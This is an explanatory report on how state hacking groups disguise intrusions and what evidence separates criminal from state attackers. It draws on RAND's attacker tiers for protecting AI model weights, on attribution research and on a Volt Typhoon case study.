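# How state hackers disguise their operations, and what an attack's apparent sophistication reveals about the attacker

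## Attacker tiers and the traces an intrusion leaves

State hacking groups break into computer networks on behalf of a government, usually as part of an intelligence service or an army, sometimes as contractors. They spy, steal, and occasionally sabotage. Some have the custom malware and knowledge of secret software flaws that these groups are known for. But in many operations, they use software that anyone can download or the victim's own administrative programs, or they pose as another group. To the victim, these operations can look much like ordinary crime.

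Suppose a company that develops AI models finds an intruder in its network who got in with an employee's password and used only ordinary tools. Whether the intruder is a criminal or a state affects whom the company should call, what the intruder probably came for and, most expensively, how much protection the company needs from now on. To start answering that question, the company needs a way to rank attackers and some idea of what evidence an intrusion leaves behind.

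### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

The American research organisation RAND has built such a ranking for AI developers. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attacks into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. (A model's weights are the learned numbers that hold its abilities, and anyone who copies them has the model.) Each category is defined by an imaginary team with a certain size, time, budget and infrastructure, and includes operations that are roughly as capable as that team, or less so. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definitions to the know-how that goes into building models.

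| Category | People | Time | Budget | Infrastructure and access | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | None beforehand | Hobbyists; experienced hackers attacking at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure; no access to the target | Individual professionals; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
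| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; no access to the target. Insiders have fewer resources but real access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, including human intelligence | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, plus state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Leading state-sponsored groups, many intelligence agencies |
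| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades, plus the same state resources | A handful of operations by the most capable states |

The most important distinction for the company is between OC3 and OC4, or in everyday terms, the criminal and state tiers. Both have a budget of about $100,000 a person, but an OC4 team is ten times larger and has a government behind it, which can protect its members from prosecution and tap a telephone network for them. The budgets cover only the operation at hand. As RAND points out, a state that has already paid for its tools and servers can mount another attack for much less than it would cost from scratch.

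The table classifies operations by the resources behind them, rather than classifying organisations. A capable hacker group appears under OC2 when it works on something it considers a low priority, and the strongest states appear under both OC4 and OC5, depending on the priority of the job. The category titles are only examples, and RAND's definitions take precedence over them. A small state unit that puts ten people on a target for a few months is therefore still running an OC3 operation. The boundaries are thresholds along a continuum, so real attackers need not cluster neatly between them.

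By definition, each category on the scale also includes the capacities of all the ones below it. An OC5 team can therefore do anything a hobbyist can, including sending the kind of emails a hobbyist would send.

RAND defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each describing the protection a system needs against operations in the attacker tier of the same number. An SL1 system can likely thwart amateurs, an SL2 system most professional opportunists, an SL3 system criminal syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system most standard operations by leading state services. RAND is more cautious about SL5, saying that such a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations by the strongest institutions. In 2024 it judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

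To decide what each level should contain, RAND's team listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to a model's weights, from unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. The team interviewed 32 experts and, with their help, scored every vector for every attacker category from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). The score represents the chance that a single operation of that category could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic defences. The team then placed each countermeasure in the lowest security level whose matching category scored above 1. For example, if a vector scored 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 3 for OC3, the defence against it would enter at SL3 and remain at SL4 and SL5. The team adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts, partly to build in redundancy. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four and SL5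 requires eight.

Besides helping to choose defences, these scores indicate which attack methods could distinguish the tiers. Only eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for everybody up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A trace of any of those eight would be almost enough by itself to point to a state-sized operation. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated several other vectors as feasible for all five categories, including exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and social engineering (tricking an employee). These exploit the defender's lapses and require little skill from the attacker. The company's intruder came in with an employee's password, so the method of entry alone doesn't rule out any of the five categories.

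The scores are less certain than they look in a table. RAND calls them a rough centre of mass of expert opinion, and most of the experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and they hardly agreed on the defences for the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker, while others held that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. This disagreement matters to the company because it is asking where the upper tiers begin.

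### One intrusion, stage by stage

An invented case shows what evidence is available. Its stages come from a public catalogue of attackers' methods kept by MITRE, an American non-profit. The catalogue sorts the methods by purpose, from reconnaissance to theft or damage. Real intrusions skip stages and return to earlier ones.

The intruder starts by reading staff profiles, conference talks and job adverts that name the company's software. This leaves almost no trace, perhaps a few visits in a web server's log. The intruder then rents a server and registers a web address that resembles that of the company's login page. The company can't see these preparations as they happen, but the rental and registration leave records elsewhere that investigators may find later.

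The intruder emails an engineer, who follows a link and types a password into a fake page. This leaves evidence in the email's wording and mistakes, the fake web address, and a login from a network address the engineer has never used. The intruder then puts a small program on the engineer's laptop. Analysts can take the program apart to see how its author writes code. They can also compute its hash, a short fingerprint that is the same for every identical copy, and look for it in other victims' reports.

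The program periodically contacts the rented server for instructions. Security specialists call this channel command and control, and it appears in the company's network records as repeated connections to a machine that nobody there has a reason to contact. The intruder also creates a spare account in case the engineer changes the password. The account's creation date helps show when the intruder was active.

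The longest stage of the intrusion is the middle, when the intruder looks around, collects more passwords, and moves from the laptop to a server and then to the storage that holds the model weights. Little of this requires malware, because the intruder can use the company's own remote administration software. The trace left by this stage is account activity, such as an engineer's account logging in at three in the morning to forty machines it had never accessed before. At the end, the intruder gathers the files in one place and sends them out, which leaves an increase in outgoing traffic and a record of the destination address.

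These traces can also show an intruder's habits. Over several weeks, the logins might fall within the same eight-hour block each day and stop at weekends. The intruder might always search the same folders first, or clean up in the same order before leaving. Analysts call such ways of working tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), and trust them a good deal as evidence.

### From traces to a known group

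The company's analysts now compare their findings with what others have reported. A common reference is MITRE's catalogue, ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as a free knowledge base drawn from real attacks. A tactic is the intruder's purpose at a given moment, such as obtaining passwords, and a technique is one way of achieving it. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October release covers 182 groups, and its section on company networks lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. The analysts list the techniques from their own case and look for groups whose profiles contain the same combination. They run similar searches for the hash, the addresses and the server.

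MITRE uses "group" to mean a cluster of activity that the security community tracks under a common name. Companies define and name these clusters differently, and sometimes disagree about what belongs in them. A match therefore shows that the analysts' case resembles earlier cases, but does not establish who carried out those earlier cases.

Some traces are also more useful than others for identifying an attacker. Rani, Saha and Shukla (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Advanced Persistent Threat Attribution*, rate thirteen types of evidence as low, medium or high on several criteria, including how directly each one points to a particular attacker and how well it resists manipulation. Network addresses, file hashes and command-and-control servers point strongly to a particular attacker and can link two attacks, but they are easy to fake or change. The attacker's choice of tools is less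 specific and just as easy to manipulate. TTPs, the malware's code and the choice of victims are rated the hardest to fake, because changing them makes the attacker less effective. The wording of messages is moderately hard to fake but is only weak evidence of identity. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but the broad ordering makes sense, because an attacker can rent a new server in minutes, while a team that has worked one way for years will find it hard to work another way.

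A single trace is usually not enough to identify an attacker. Rani and colleagues describe the SolarWinds case of 2020, in which attackers hid malware in updates to a widely used network-management program and so reached United States government agencies and large companies. Investigators attributed the campaign to APT29, a group backed by the Russian state. They relied on four kinds of evidence, each of which would have been arguable alone: similarities between the new malware and older APT29 code, the command-and-control domains, the attackers' months of quiet work with legitimate accounts, and the choice of victims, which suited an intelligence service.

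The invented intruder has left far less evidence, and much of it comes from tools that many groups use. One entry in the catalogue, MITRE's *Obtain Capabilities* (2020), covers attackers who buy, steal or download ready-made tools. Its more than a hundred examples include APT29, the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon, and Sandworm, a unit of Russian military intelligence. They also include the criminal groups FIN7 and Wizard Spider and the ransomware gang Play. Cobalt Strike, a commercial program for testing a network's defences, appears under APT29, Sandworm, FIN7 and Wizard Spider. If the company's analysts find it on the engineer's laptop, they will find both state and criminal suspects in the catalogue.

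### Who did it, how capable they are, and what they wanted

"Is this a criminal or a state?" sounds like one question, but it runs together three that can have unrelated answers.

Attribution means identifying who carried out an attack. Prosecutors need it before they can charge anybody, and governments need it before they impose sanctions. Security companies tend to approach it slowly. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, starts with a cluster of related activity, promotes it to a temporary group as evidence builds up, and names an actor only at the end. It considers the earlier steps useful even if it never names an actor. Secureworks, another security firm, also distinguishes the group visible in the activity from the actor behind it in its *Threat Groups* documentation, and warns that the actor is harder to identify reliably.

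An attacker's tier on RAND's scale reflects its resources, and it matters more than the attacker's name when choosing a security level. The company could estimate the tier without knowing the name. Evidence that the intruder had intercepted traffic inside a national telephone network would suggest OC4 or above, even if nobody could say which country was responsible. Conversely, analysts may be confident that a certain intelligence service was behind an intrusion and still not know whether they caught a top-priority operation or the work of a junior team.

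Motive can't be safely inferred from the other two answers, because the assumption that criminals want money and states want secrets doesn't always hold. Unit 42 labels its clusters by suspected motive where it can, with "CRI" for criminal, before it has named any actor, which at least keeps the two judgements separate. The catalogue includes a Chinese group, APT41, that the security firm FireEye described in 2019 as both an espionage and a cybercrime operation. A criminal gang might also steal model weights to sell to a government.

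### Three ways to disguise an operation

So far, the intruder in the invented case has not tried to hide their identity. An intruder who wants to hide can leave few traces, traces that many groups share, or traces that belong to somebody else.

To leave few traces, the intruder installs no program on the laptop and works entirely through stolen accounts and software the company already runs, which is usually called living off the land. MITRE classes its aim as "Stealth", the tactic of hiding one's actions so that they pass for normal behaviour. Analysts then have no program file to take apart, and perhaps no command-and-control server to examine either. They are left with account activity, and must work out which of the engineer's logins were really the engineer's. The company may also never notice the intrusion, and RAND warns that known attacks are only a subset of the real ones.

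An intruder whose traces match those of other groups can be much less careful. The file, the server and the recognisable tool are all genuine, but unrelated groups can buy, download or copy the same tool, so the evidence fits too many suspects. Even habits become less useful as evidence, because a technique that analysts had thought unique to one group may turn up in another's work.

In a false flag operation, the intruder leaves traces that point to someone else. They might reuse a known group's code, write comments in a foreign language, work during another country's office hours, or send a ransom demand in a gang's name. Ratings by Rani and colleagues suggest that addresses, servers, tools and public claims of responsibility are easy to fake, while convincingly imitating another team's code and habits takes real work.

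An intruder can combine these methods, but they lead to different mistakes. Analysts who find few traces, or only traces that several groups share, can at least recognise that they do not know who the attacker was, whereas a successful false flag convinces them of a wrong answer. If a state service steals a company's model weights and leaves a ransom note signed by a well-known gang, the company may misjudge the attacker's identity, tier and motive, and then base its defences on those mistakes.

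## Three views on what an attacker's methods reveal

Security specialists disagree about how much the company could learn about its intruder's tier from the intrusion alone. Some treat an attacker's methods as usable evidence of its resources. Others hold that methods show only the least an attacker can do. A third group doubts that "criminal" and "state" still describe two different kinds of attacker. Some of these views can be held together, and RAND's work contains arguments for two of them.

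### Methods as evidence of tier

Advanced methods require money and skill, so finding one in an attack narrows the list of suspects. A zero-day, for example, is a software flaw that the vendor doesn't know about and so hasn't patched. RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for one that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser. That is fifty times the entire budget of an OC2 operation and half the budget of an OC3 operation. An investigator who finds such a flaw in use has good reason to stop suspecting amateurs.

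The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, ranked attackers this way before RAND did, sorting them into six tiers in 2013. According to Defense One's *DOD highly vulnerable to cyberattack from sophisticated opponents* (2013), attackers in the top two tiers could spend billions of dollars and many years creating flaws in systems that appeared well protected. The board thought only a few countries could do this, including the United States, China and Russia.

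Groups also have habits, and researchers have built programs that try to recognise them. Rani and colleagues list four such methods based on tactics, techniques and procedures (TTPs), one of which also uses the software involved. Their developers report accuracies between 94% and 97.3%. The program in *Chasing the Shadows* (2024) compares which techniques appear, the sequences in which they occur at each stage of an attack, and how often they occur. It outperformed every other method its developers tried. This is plausible, since two groups may both steal passwords and copy files but in a different order.

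The accuracy figures probably overstate how well these programs work. Rani and colleagues point out that developers usually test on few groups, only three in one case. Nearly all the programs also have to choose from the groups they were trained on, so they will attribute a new group's attack to one of those. A real investigator can't assume that the culprit is already on the list. The survey found only one method that could answer "none of these". Its accuracy was 58.4%, although it is only loosely comparable with the others because it worked from the wording of threat reports.

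A more basic difficulty is that many groups share the same habits. Saha, Lindorfer and Caballero (2025), in *From IOCs to Group Profiles*, searched public records for behaviour linked to only one group. Of the 152 groups then in ATT&CK, only 52, or 34%, had a technique that no other group used. A larger share, 73%, used a unique program, but in Malpedia, a public catalogue covering 800 groups, that figure fell to 24%. When the researchers pooled both sources and added exploited flaws and further techniques from the underlying reports, 64% of groups still had nothing unique to them. Some of the remaining 36% may appear unique only because the records are incomplete. For instance, flooding a network with traffic was linked to only one group, although the technique is not rare.

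Saha and colleagues acknowledge that a combination of ordinary behaviours might still identify a group. They also describe a study in which Max van der Horst and colleagues interviewed 15 specialists in ransomware attribution. The specialists relied more on details such as web addresses than on TTPs, which they found too generic.

These results undermine attribution to a specific group more than they undermine judgments about an attacker's tier. Saha and colleagues counted techniques that belong to a single group. A technique used by twenty state groups and no criminals would fail their test, yet it would be excellent evidence that a state was involved. An attribution system can also name the wrong group but get the tier right. *AURA* (2025) presents an automated system that mistook one Russian state group, APT28, for another, APT29, and the North Korean group Lazarus for Kimsuky, which is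 also North Korean. In both cases the right group was its second choice, and its first choice would still have correctly indicated that a state was responsible. The developers picked these examples to illustrate the pattern, so the examples don't show how common it is.

*ARCANE* (2026) describes something similar among highly sophisticated attackers, who reportedly become hard to tell apart because they take the same precautions. They route traffic through the anonymity network Tor, change tools often and fake their language settings. Such caution would be only weak evidence of a high tier, because anybody can install Tor.

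Those who read methods as evidence can also appeal to base rates. Most intrusions are criminal. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Cybercrime* (2025) reports that Google's incident responders handled almost four times as many intrusions by financially motivated groups as by state-backed ones in 2024. Suppose that forty of fifty intrusions are criminal and ten are by states, and that nine in ten of the criminal ones but six in ten of the state ones involve only ordinary tools. (The last two proportions are invented.) Then 36 criminal intrusions and six state ones would involve only ordinary tools, so finding only such tools would raise the odds that the attacker is a criminal from 4:1 to 6:1. Most of the confidence in that conclusion would come from the base rate, and the tools would add a little.

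Even a defender who distrusts all of this needs some ranking of attackers to plan. RAND acknowledges that attackers differ in funding, expertise, staff, infrastructure and prior access, and that a single scale loses some of this detail, but the scale gives everyone a common measure. General security frameworks have tended to let each organisation set its own requirements, and RAND warns that organisations can then reach very different conclusions about what it takes to keep out the same attacker. It considers that reasonable when a company is risking only its own money, but much less so when a theft could endanger the public. AI companies' voluntary safety policies also often tie security measures to the attackers that a model should withstand, which requires an agreed list of attackers. Each security level also costs far more than the one below, so a company has to know which attackers it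 is paying to keep out.

### Methods as a minimum

An attacker who can get in with a stolen password has little reason to use anything more advanced. If a victim notices a zero-day and the vendor patches it, the flaw becomes useless against every target that installs the update. RAND observes that large organisations spend heavily to find flaws in widely used software and then use them in many operations, each of which risks exposing the flaw. So a state service has good reason to save its best tools for targets that resist simpler ones.

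The Defense Science Board's 2013 six-tier study also contains evidence for this view. The board looked at exercises in which "red teams", hackers playing the enemy, attacked American military networks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Flimsy cybersecurity for US military is 'magnet to US opponents'* reports that they got in with "relative ease", using widely available hacking programs. If those programs were enough, a foreign intelligence service would not have needed to reveal more advanced methods, and investigators might have put its attack in a low tier.

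The price of a tool can also mislead about how much an attacker spent on a particular attack. Even if a zero-day costs $500,000, a state that already has a stock of them spends little extra on one more attack, as RAND's point about tools already paid for implies. The state might even let a junior team use the same stock against a minor target. Finding the zero-day would then suggest that a wealthy organisation was behind the intruder, but it wouldn't show that the organisation considered this victim a priority, which is much of the difference between OC4 and OC5.

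The record of past attacks is also biased, because it contains only the ones that somebody noticed. RAND says that most campaigns by advanced groups last for years before anybody discovers them. Many of the national security experts it spoke to said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check that claim, but if it is even roughly right, then, as RAND concludes, an analysis based only on detected operations will systematically underestimate how feasible and how frequent advanced methods are. The attribution programs have the same problem, since their training data leaves out whatever a state's most careful teams do without getting caught.

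Guitton and Korzak argued in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution* (2013) that an attack's sophistication may not be enough to determine its origin. Ben Buchanan criticised the word "sophisticated" in the Belfer Center's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, noting that "sophisticated cyber attack" had become the standard description of break-ins at insurers, banks, film studios and the Pentagon.

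A column making the same argument, The Cipher Brief's *Mitigating “The Legend of Sophistication” in Cyber Operations*, says that many of these intrusions look less sophisticated on closer inspection. It suggests several reasons for the exaggeration. A victim may hope for an easier or larger insurance payout, security companies compete for attention, and journalists rarely have the forensic data needed to judge. Apparent sophistication can therefore be wrong in both directions, because victims and commentators overstate it while capable attackers show less skill than they have, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

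On this view, an attacker's methods set a lower bound on its capability. Finding any of the eight attack vectors that RAND's experts considered infeasible for everybody below OC4 is still evidence of a more capable attacker. But the company can't conclude from their absence that the attacker is less capable. In the example of the fifty intrusions, suppose that states, like criminals, use only ordinary tools nine times in ten. Investigators would then see 36 criminal intrusions and nine state ones that used only ordinary tools, so the odds that such an intrusion was criminal would stay at four to one.

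### Are criminals and states still different tiers?

A US Air Force colonel reportedly coined the term "advanced persistent threat" (APT) in 2007, and the security industry came to use it for groups that spy for governments. Selena Larson, in *Why Biasing Advanced Persistent Threats over Cybercrime is a Security Risk* (2024), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI, thinks the term is no longer useful. Criminals now use zero-days, she writes, and they can afford to develop them, since ransomware brought in about $1 billion in 2023. Messages leaked from the Conti ransomware gang in 2022 showed that it had the structure, staff and investment to build sophisticated tools. State groups have also copied techniques that criminals invented. Larson calls "APT versus cybercrime" a false dichotomy and counts some of the most successful criminals among the most persistent and sophisticated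 threats.

Google Threat Intelligence Group describes the opposite trend, in which states draw on criminals' tools and services. Specialists in the cybercrime market sell malware, stolen passwords and access to networks, and states can buy these too. Buying is often cheaper than building, and it helps the state's activity blend in with ordinary crime. Google describes how groups linked to Russian military intelligence, including Sandworm, now manage their tools as "low-equity". If investigators expose a bought program, the intelligence service doesn't have to pay to develop a replacement. States also hire or coerce criminals to carry out operations, and some let their own hackers steal for profit, which saves the government part of the cost of supporting them.

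The security firm NCC Group draws a similar conclusion from more recent cases. Matt Hull, its vice-president for cyber intelligence, told Infosecurity Magazine (2026) that organisations could once distinguish fairly clearly between ransomware attacks and state operations. He said the distinction "is becoming increasingly difficult to make" because attackers share infrastructure and tools and some states hide behind established ransomware brands.

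This evidence is strong on how state hackers and criminals mix, but much weaker on whether they have become equally capable. An intelligence service that buys criminal malware still has its own, along with any telephone networks it can tap. Google's analysts still distinguish between the two groups. They say that CIGAR, also known as RomCom, which moved from crime into spying on Ukraine, has access to several zero-days, which is unusual for a typical criminal group. That judgement only makes sense if criminals and states usually differ in capability. The mixing is also not entirely new, since Google's list of criminals working for governments starts with a hacker the KGB employed in 1986.

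Larson's argument is mostly about harm and attention. Most organisations are far more likely to be attacked by criminals than by spies, and a hospital that can't treat patients suffers the same whoever locked its computers. An AI developer worried about its model weights is in a different position. Larson says that states pursue long-term strategic aims, often without visible or immediate harm to the victim, and the quiet theft of model weights fits that description well.

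The convergence makes RAND's scale somewhat harder to apply. RAND combines money, people, infrastructure and state support in a single ranking, which treats them as if they rise together. A rich gang might match an OC4 operation in staff and budget, by hiring a hundred people and spending $10 million, but still have no government to intercept communications for it. A small gang working for an intelligence service might have that support without the staff or budget. RAND allows for such cases by advising readers to look for the category that fits best and to adapt their defences where the expected attacker differs from it.

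### Defining a tier and inferring one

RAND's scale is consistent with the argument that methods show only an attacker's minimum capability, because it defines each category by the resources attackers have, whether or not they use them. Someone who sees only a simple attack can't tell from it how capable the attacker is, but that difficulty doesn't affect how the categories are defined.

The company also can't infer the category of attacker from the method using RAND's feasibility scores alone, because they rate how feasible a method is for a given category. It would also need to know how common each kind of attacker is among those interested in the company, and how often each kind chooses that method when others are available. The scores do account for whether an attacker would be willing to use a method, but only "when necessary to steal model weights", so a state might score high on a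 method that it almost never uses because it hardly ever needs to.

Some of RAND's choices make sense for deciding how much protection to build but would be odd in a tool for identifying intruders. OC3 includes both criminal syndicates and disgruntled employees, who leave very different traces, because a company needs to invest about the same amount to defend against either. Each score in that category also reflects whichever member is best at the method being scored. RAND does suggest matching a category to "the details of the specific operation", but it is referring to threats that readers foresee when planning their defences. It never claims that an observer can infer the category from an incident.

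The company can use the scale to describe the attacks it wants to withstand without knowing who has already broken in. But an intruder's use of ordinary tools is doubtful evidence that it was an OC3 gang.

### Five points in dispute

Behind the three positions are five more specific disagreements, most of which evidence could help to settle.

1. Does the method used show the capability held? Both sides accept that a rare method says something about the attacker. They differ over simple ones. Somebody who trusts methods as evidence would expect a capable intruder to reveal more over several months, on meeting an obstacle that ordinary tools can't get past. That depends on the victim having such an obstacle. The Chinese state group Volt Typhoon, which worked largely with its victims' own software, is an obvious test.

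2. Do shared tools erase the evidence? The way a state and a gang use the same program might still distinguish them, and *Chasing the Shadows* gives some reason for hope, because two groups with identical tools could still differ in the order and frequency of their actions. NCC Group, despite its warnings about convergence, likewise advises defenders to give behaviour, context and the attacker's objectives priority over technical signatures.

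3. Does deception survive investigation? NCC Group could describe how an Iranian state group posed as the Chaos ransomware gang, so at least some disguises fail. But a disguise that works goes into the records as an ordinary crime. The known cases can show how investigators expose a false flag, and they can't show how often one succeeds.

4. Does AI make attackers alike? *Synthetic APTs* (2026) claims that AI agents fundamentally undermine attribution by TTPs, since they allow individuals to operate like well-known state groups. That would threaten judgements of tier as well as names, because a method that once required a large skilled team would no longer be evidence of one.

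5. Should a defender's security level depend on any of this? Larson would have organisations ask about risk and impact before asking who attacked them, and build defences against behaviour regardless of who is behind it. Those who trust methods as evidence would let past intruders guide spending, which has the attraction of being cheaper if the intruders really were criminals. RAND's levels need a decision about which attackers to withstand, and RAND leaves that decision to others. The company could base it on what a thief could do with the weights and who would want them, and it could have answered both questions before anybody broke in.

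## Volt Typhoon and whether simple methods mean a weak attacker

The United States and its allies say the hacking group Volt Typhoon works for the Chinese state. It has broken into American power, water, transport and communications companies. Once inside, it has mostly used stolen passwords and software the companies already had. If an attacker's methods reliably reflected its resources, many of these intrusions would rank near the bottom of RAND's scale.

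In May 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and foreign partners issued the first official warning, *People's Republic of China State-Sponsored Cyber Actor Living off the Land*. It described newly discovered activity in critical infrastructure networks. By February 2024, the American agencies had investigated several victims and published a much fuller account, *PRC state-sponsored actors compromise and maintain persistent access to U.S. critical infrastructure*. The victims were on the American mainland and in territories such as Guam. Some were small organisations with little security, but they provided critical services to larger organisations or important places.

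From the group's behaviour, the agencies concluded with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt these services in a crisis or war with the United States. Spies normally copy secrets, but once these intruders had working accounts, they did little apart from exploring and stealing fresh passwords. They were interested in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and switches. At one water company, they spent nine months moving between servers and reached one next to the control equipment. It held saved connections that potentially led to water treatment plants, wells and an electrical substation. The documents they collected included diagrams of electrical relays and switchgear. In some networks, the agencies found signs that the group had kept its access for at least five years.

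### What each step left behind

Volt Typhoon typically broke in through edge devices, the routers, firewalls and similar machines that connect a company's network to the internet. This kind of break-in leaves no deceptive email or fake login page for investigators to find, and the device may keep too few records to show what happened. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cisco Vulnerability Exploited Months Before Disclosure, Google Warns* reports that the security firm Mandiant made this point in 2026 about the systems that manage such devices. In one Volt Typhoon case, traces of the attack survived in the crash log of an unpatched firewall. But the group often used publicly available attack code for known flaws, so many other attackers could have left even a clear trace of the break-in.

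Next, the group looked for administrators' passwords, and sometimes found one stored insecurely on the edge device. With an administrator's account, it could copy the database of accounts from the server that checks everybody's login. The passwords in that database are scrambled, and CISA thinks the group unscrambled them on its own computers, where the victim couldn't see the attempts. Volt Typhoon could then log in correctly the first time, without the string of failed logins that guessing passwords on a live system causes.

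The timing may have looked ordinary too. The group studied how its victims' staff behaved, and in some cases it may have avoided using stolen accounts outside working hours. An investigator watching for mass logins in the middle of the night could easily overlook an engineer's account that logs in to two machines at 10:30 a.m.

Once inside, the intruders rarely used malware. They typed commands into the administrative programs that come with Windows, so analysts usually had no malicious file to take apart or hash to search for. The agencies did find Mimikatz, a password-stealing program, and a free program for relaying traffic that the group had disguised. Analysts could examine these, but many unrelated groups use the same tools.

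Volt Typhoon also disguised where its connections came from. An investigator would normally look for repeated connections to a suspicious rented server, but the group relayed its traffic through hijacked routers in homes and small offices, many of them so old that the manufacturer no longer supported them. To the victim, the connection seemed to come from somebody's house. Recognising the router as hijacked wouldn't necessarily have identified the group, because several Chinese state groups used one such network of routers, according to *KV-botnet* by Black Lotus Labs (the research team of Lumen, an American telecoms company). NCSC-NZ's *Defending against China-nexus covert networks of compromised devices* (2026) reports that by April 2026, officials believed most China-linked hackers used this kind of relay.

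Finally, the group selectively deleted logs. This can attract attention, because Windows records an event when somebody clears the security log. CISA advises investigating every such event, since organisations seldom have a reason to clear their logs.

### Telling an intruder from the staff

Each of these steps can look legitimate by itself. To notice them, a company needs a baseline, which is a record of what its staff and machines normally do.

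Suppose a company's administrators log in to servers 200 times a day, and an intruder with one of their passwords logs in twice a month. Over five years, the administrators log in 365,000 times and the intruder 120 times, or about once for every 3,000 administrator logins. An alarm that went off at every administrator login would be useless. An alarm that went off when an administrator who had never used the accounts database copied it might sound a few times a year, and somebody could check each case. To set the second alarm, though, the company has to know who normally uses the database. CISA says many organisations have no such baseline of normal activity, and that the usual evidence, such as hashes and addresses, is generally missing in these cases.

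The company also needs old records. If it keeps its logs for 90 days and discovers the intruder after five years, it can examine only about the last 5% of the intrusion, and the records of the original break-in will be gone. One victim probably lost copies of its accounts database from three servers over four years. Three months of logs could easily have covered none of those thefts.

The February 2024 advisory therefore tells organisations to log application, access and security events and store the logs centrally. It points investigators to certain Windows application logs, which tend to last longer than security logs and can show that someone copied the accounts database. It also recommends looking for an account that logs in from two distant places within a short time, and for unusual traffic between the office network and the control equipment. To keep the group out, organisations should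 patch edge devices, replace unsupported ones and use login checks that still work when an employee has given away a password. A confirmed victim should assume the intruder has every account and reset all passwords.

A login's location will look normal if the intruder's last relay is a router in the victim's region, unless the real employee is somewhere else at the time. CISA mentions a free tool from Sandia National Laboratories that records the timing of connections, which can reveal a relay, but warns that plenty of relayed traffic has nothing to do with Volt Typhoon.

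NCSC's *Defending Against China-Nexus Covert Networks of Compromised Devices*, the British-led advice of April 2026, focuses more on the edge devices themselves. It tells all organisations to map these devices and establish a baseline of their normal traffic, especially for remote-access connections. If an organisation relies only on static defences, such as fixed lists of suspicious addresses, attackers may get past them.

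A large AI developer could pay for all this, but many of Volt Typhoon's victims could not. *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes an interview with Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior American energy official, who described small utilities near military bases "where you have one person working on IT". A state has little need for anything better than an old flaw and a stolen password against such a victim, so the attack's simplicity may reflect the victim's weak defences more than the attacker's ability.

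### Four qualities behind one word

CISA calls the group's approach "sophisticated" in a passage about searching Windows logs with a built-in program. The word makes much more sense as a description of careful preparation than of advanced tools. A single score for sophistication would combine preparation and tools.

The table compares the intrusions in the February 2024 advisory with those of a hypothetical ransomware gang that has bought a zero-day. It scores four qualities separately, each from 1 to 5. The scores are rough judgements, and another analyst might well change some of them by a point.

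| Quality | Volt Typhoon's usual intrusions | Invented gang with a zero-day |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of tools | 1: public attack code and built-in programs | 5: the zero-day |
| Knowledge of the target | 5: studied the network, its staff and its control equipment | 4: studied the victim's finances and backups |
| Discipline | 4: little activity and selective deletion of logs, but some trial and error | 4: quiet until it locks the files |
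| Patience | 5: years of access | 2: three weeks from entry to ransom demand |
| Total | 15 | 15 |

Both operations score 15 out of 20, but they have little in common. To stop the gang, a defender has to notice it within three weeks and keep backups the gang can't reach. The same defender could miss Volt Typhoon for years if they looked only for sudden changes.

A victim is likely to notice an intruder's unfamiliar tools first, because they stand out. Other qualities, such as the intruder's knowledge of the target, take longer to see. Volt Typhoon's choice of what to look for showed how well it knew its targets. The intruders copied an administrator's web-browser history and returned about four months later for the passwords saved in the same browser. In some cases they also went after the personal email accounts of important IT staff. None of these steps requires rare skill, but together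 they take time and attention.

Volt Typhoon's discipline is harder to judge than its reputation suggests. In the browser case, the intruders failed in their first attempt to copy the history file and had to find another way. Industry investigators quoted by CISA thought that some of the group's commands looked "exploratory or experimental", because the operators kept adjusting and repeating them. Analysts who saw only those few minutes might have suspected a beginner. The operators may have been junior or unfamiliar with the network, so their mistakes are weak evidence about the organisation behind them.

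Patience may be the most useful of the four for telling a criminal from a state. An unused stolen account costs almost nothing to keep, and five years of access don't imply five years of full-time work. But a criminal has to make money from the access, by demanding a ransom or selling it. An intruder who returns to a water company for years to renew passwords, without asking for anything, probably has a sponsor who pays for access itself. The victim can only see this in hindsight, because in the first month an intruder who is waiting looks the same as one who has lost interest.

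### The zero-day in Versa Director

According to the February 2024 advisory, Volt Typhoon was good at finding and using zero-days, even though it often relied on known flaws. Six months later, Black Lotus Labs' *Taking the Crossroads* (2024) gave a detailed example, in which hackers exploited an unknown flaw in Versa Director, a program that internet providers and IT contractors use to manage their customers' networks. The hackers then installed VersaMem, a program written specifically for Versa Director. It captured passwords as people logged in, and its additional parts ran only in the server's memory, leaving no files on the disk for investigators to find.

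The researchers identified five victims, four of them American. The earliest known American break-in took place on 12 June 2024, five days after somebody uploaded a copy of VersaMem to VirusTotal, a website that checks files with many antivirus programs. In mid-August, none of those programs recognised it as malicious. This operation would score 5 on novelty of tools.

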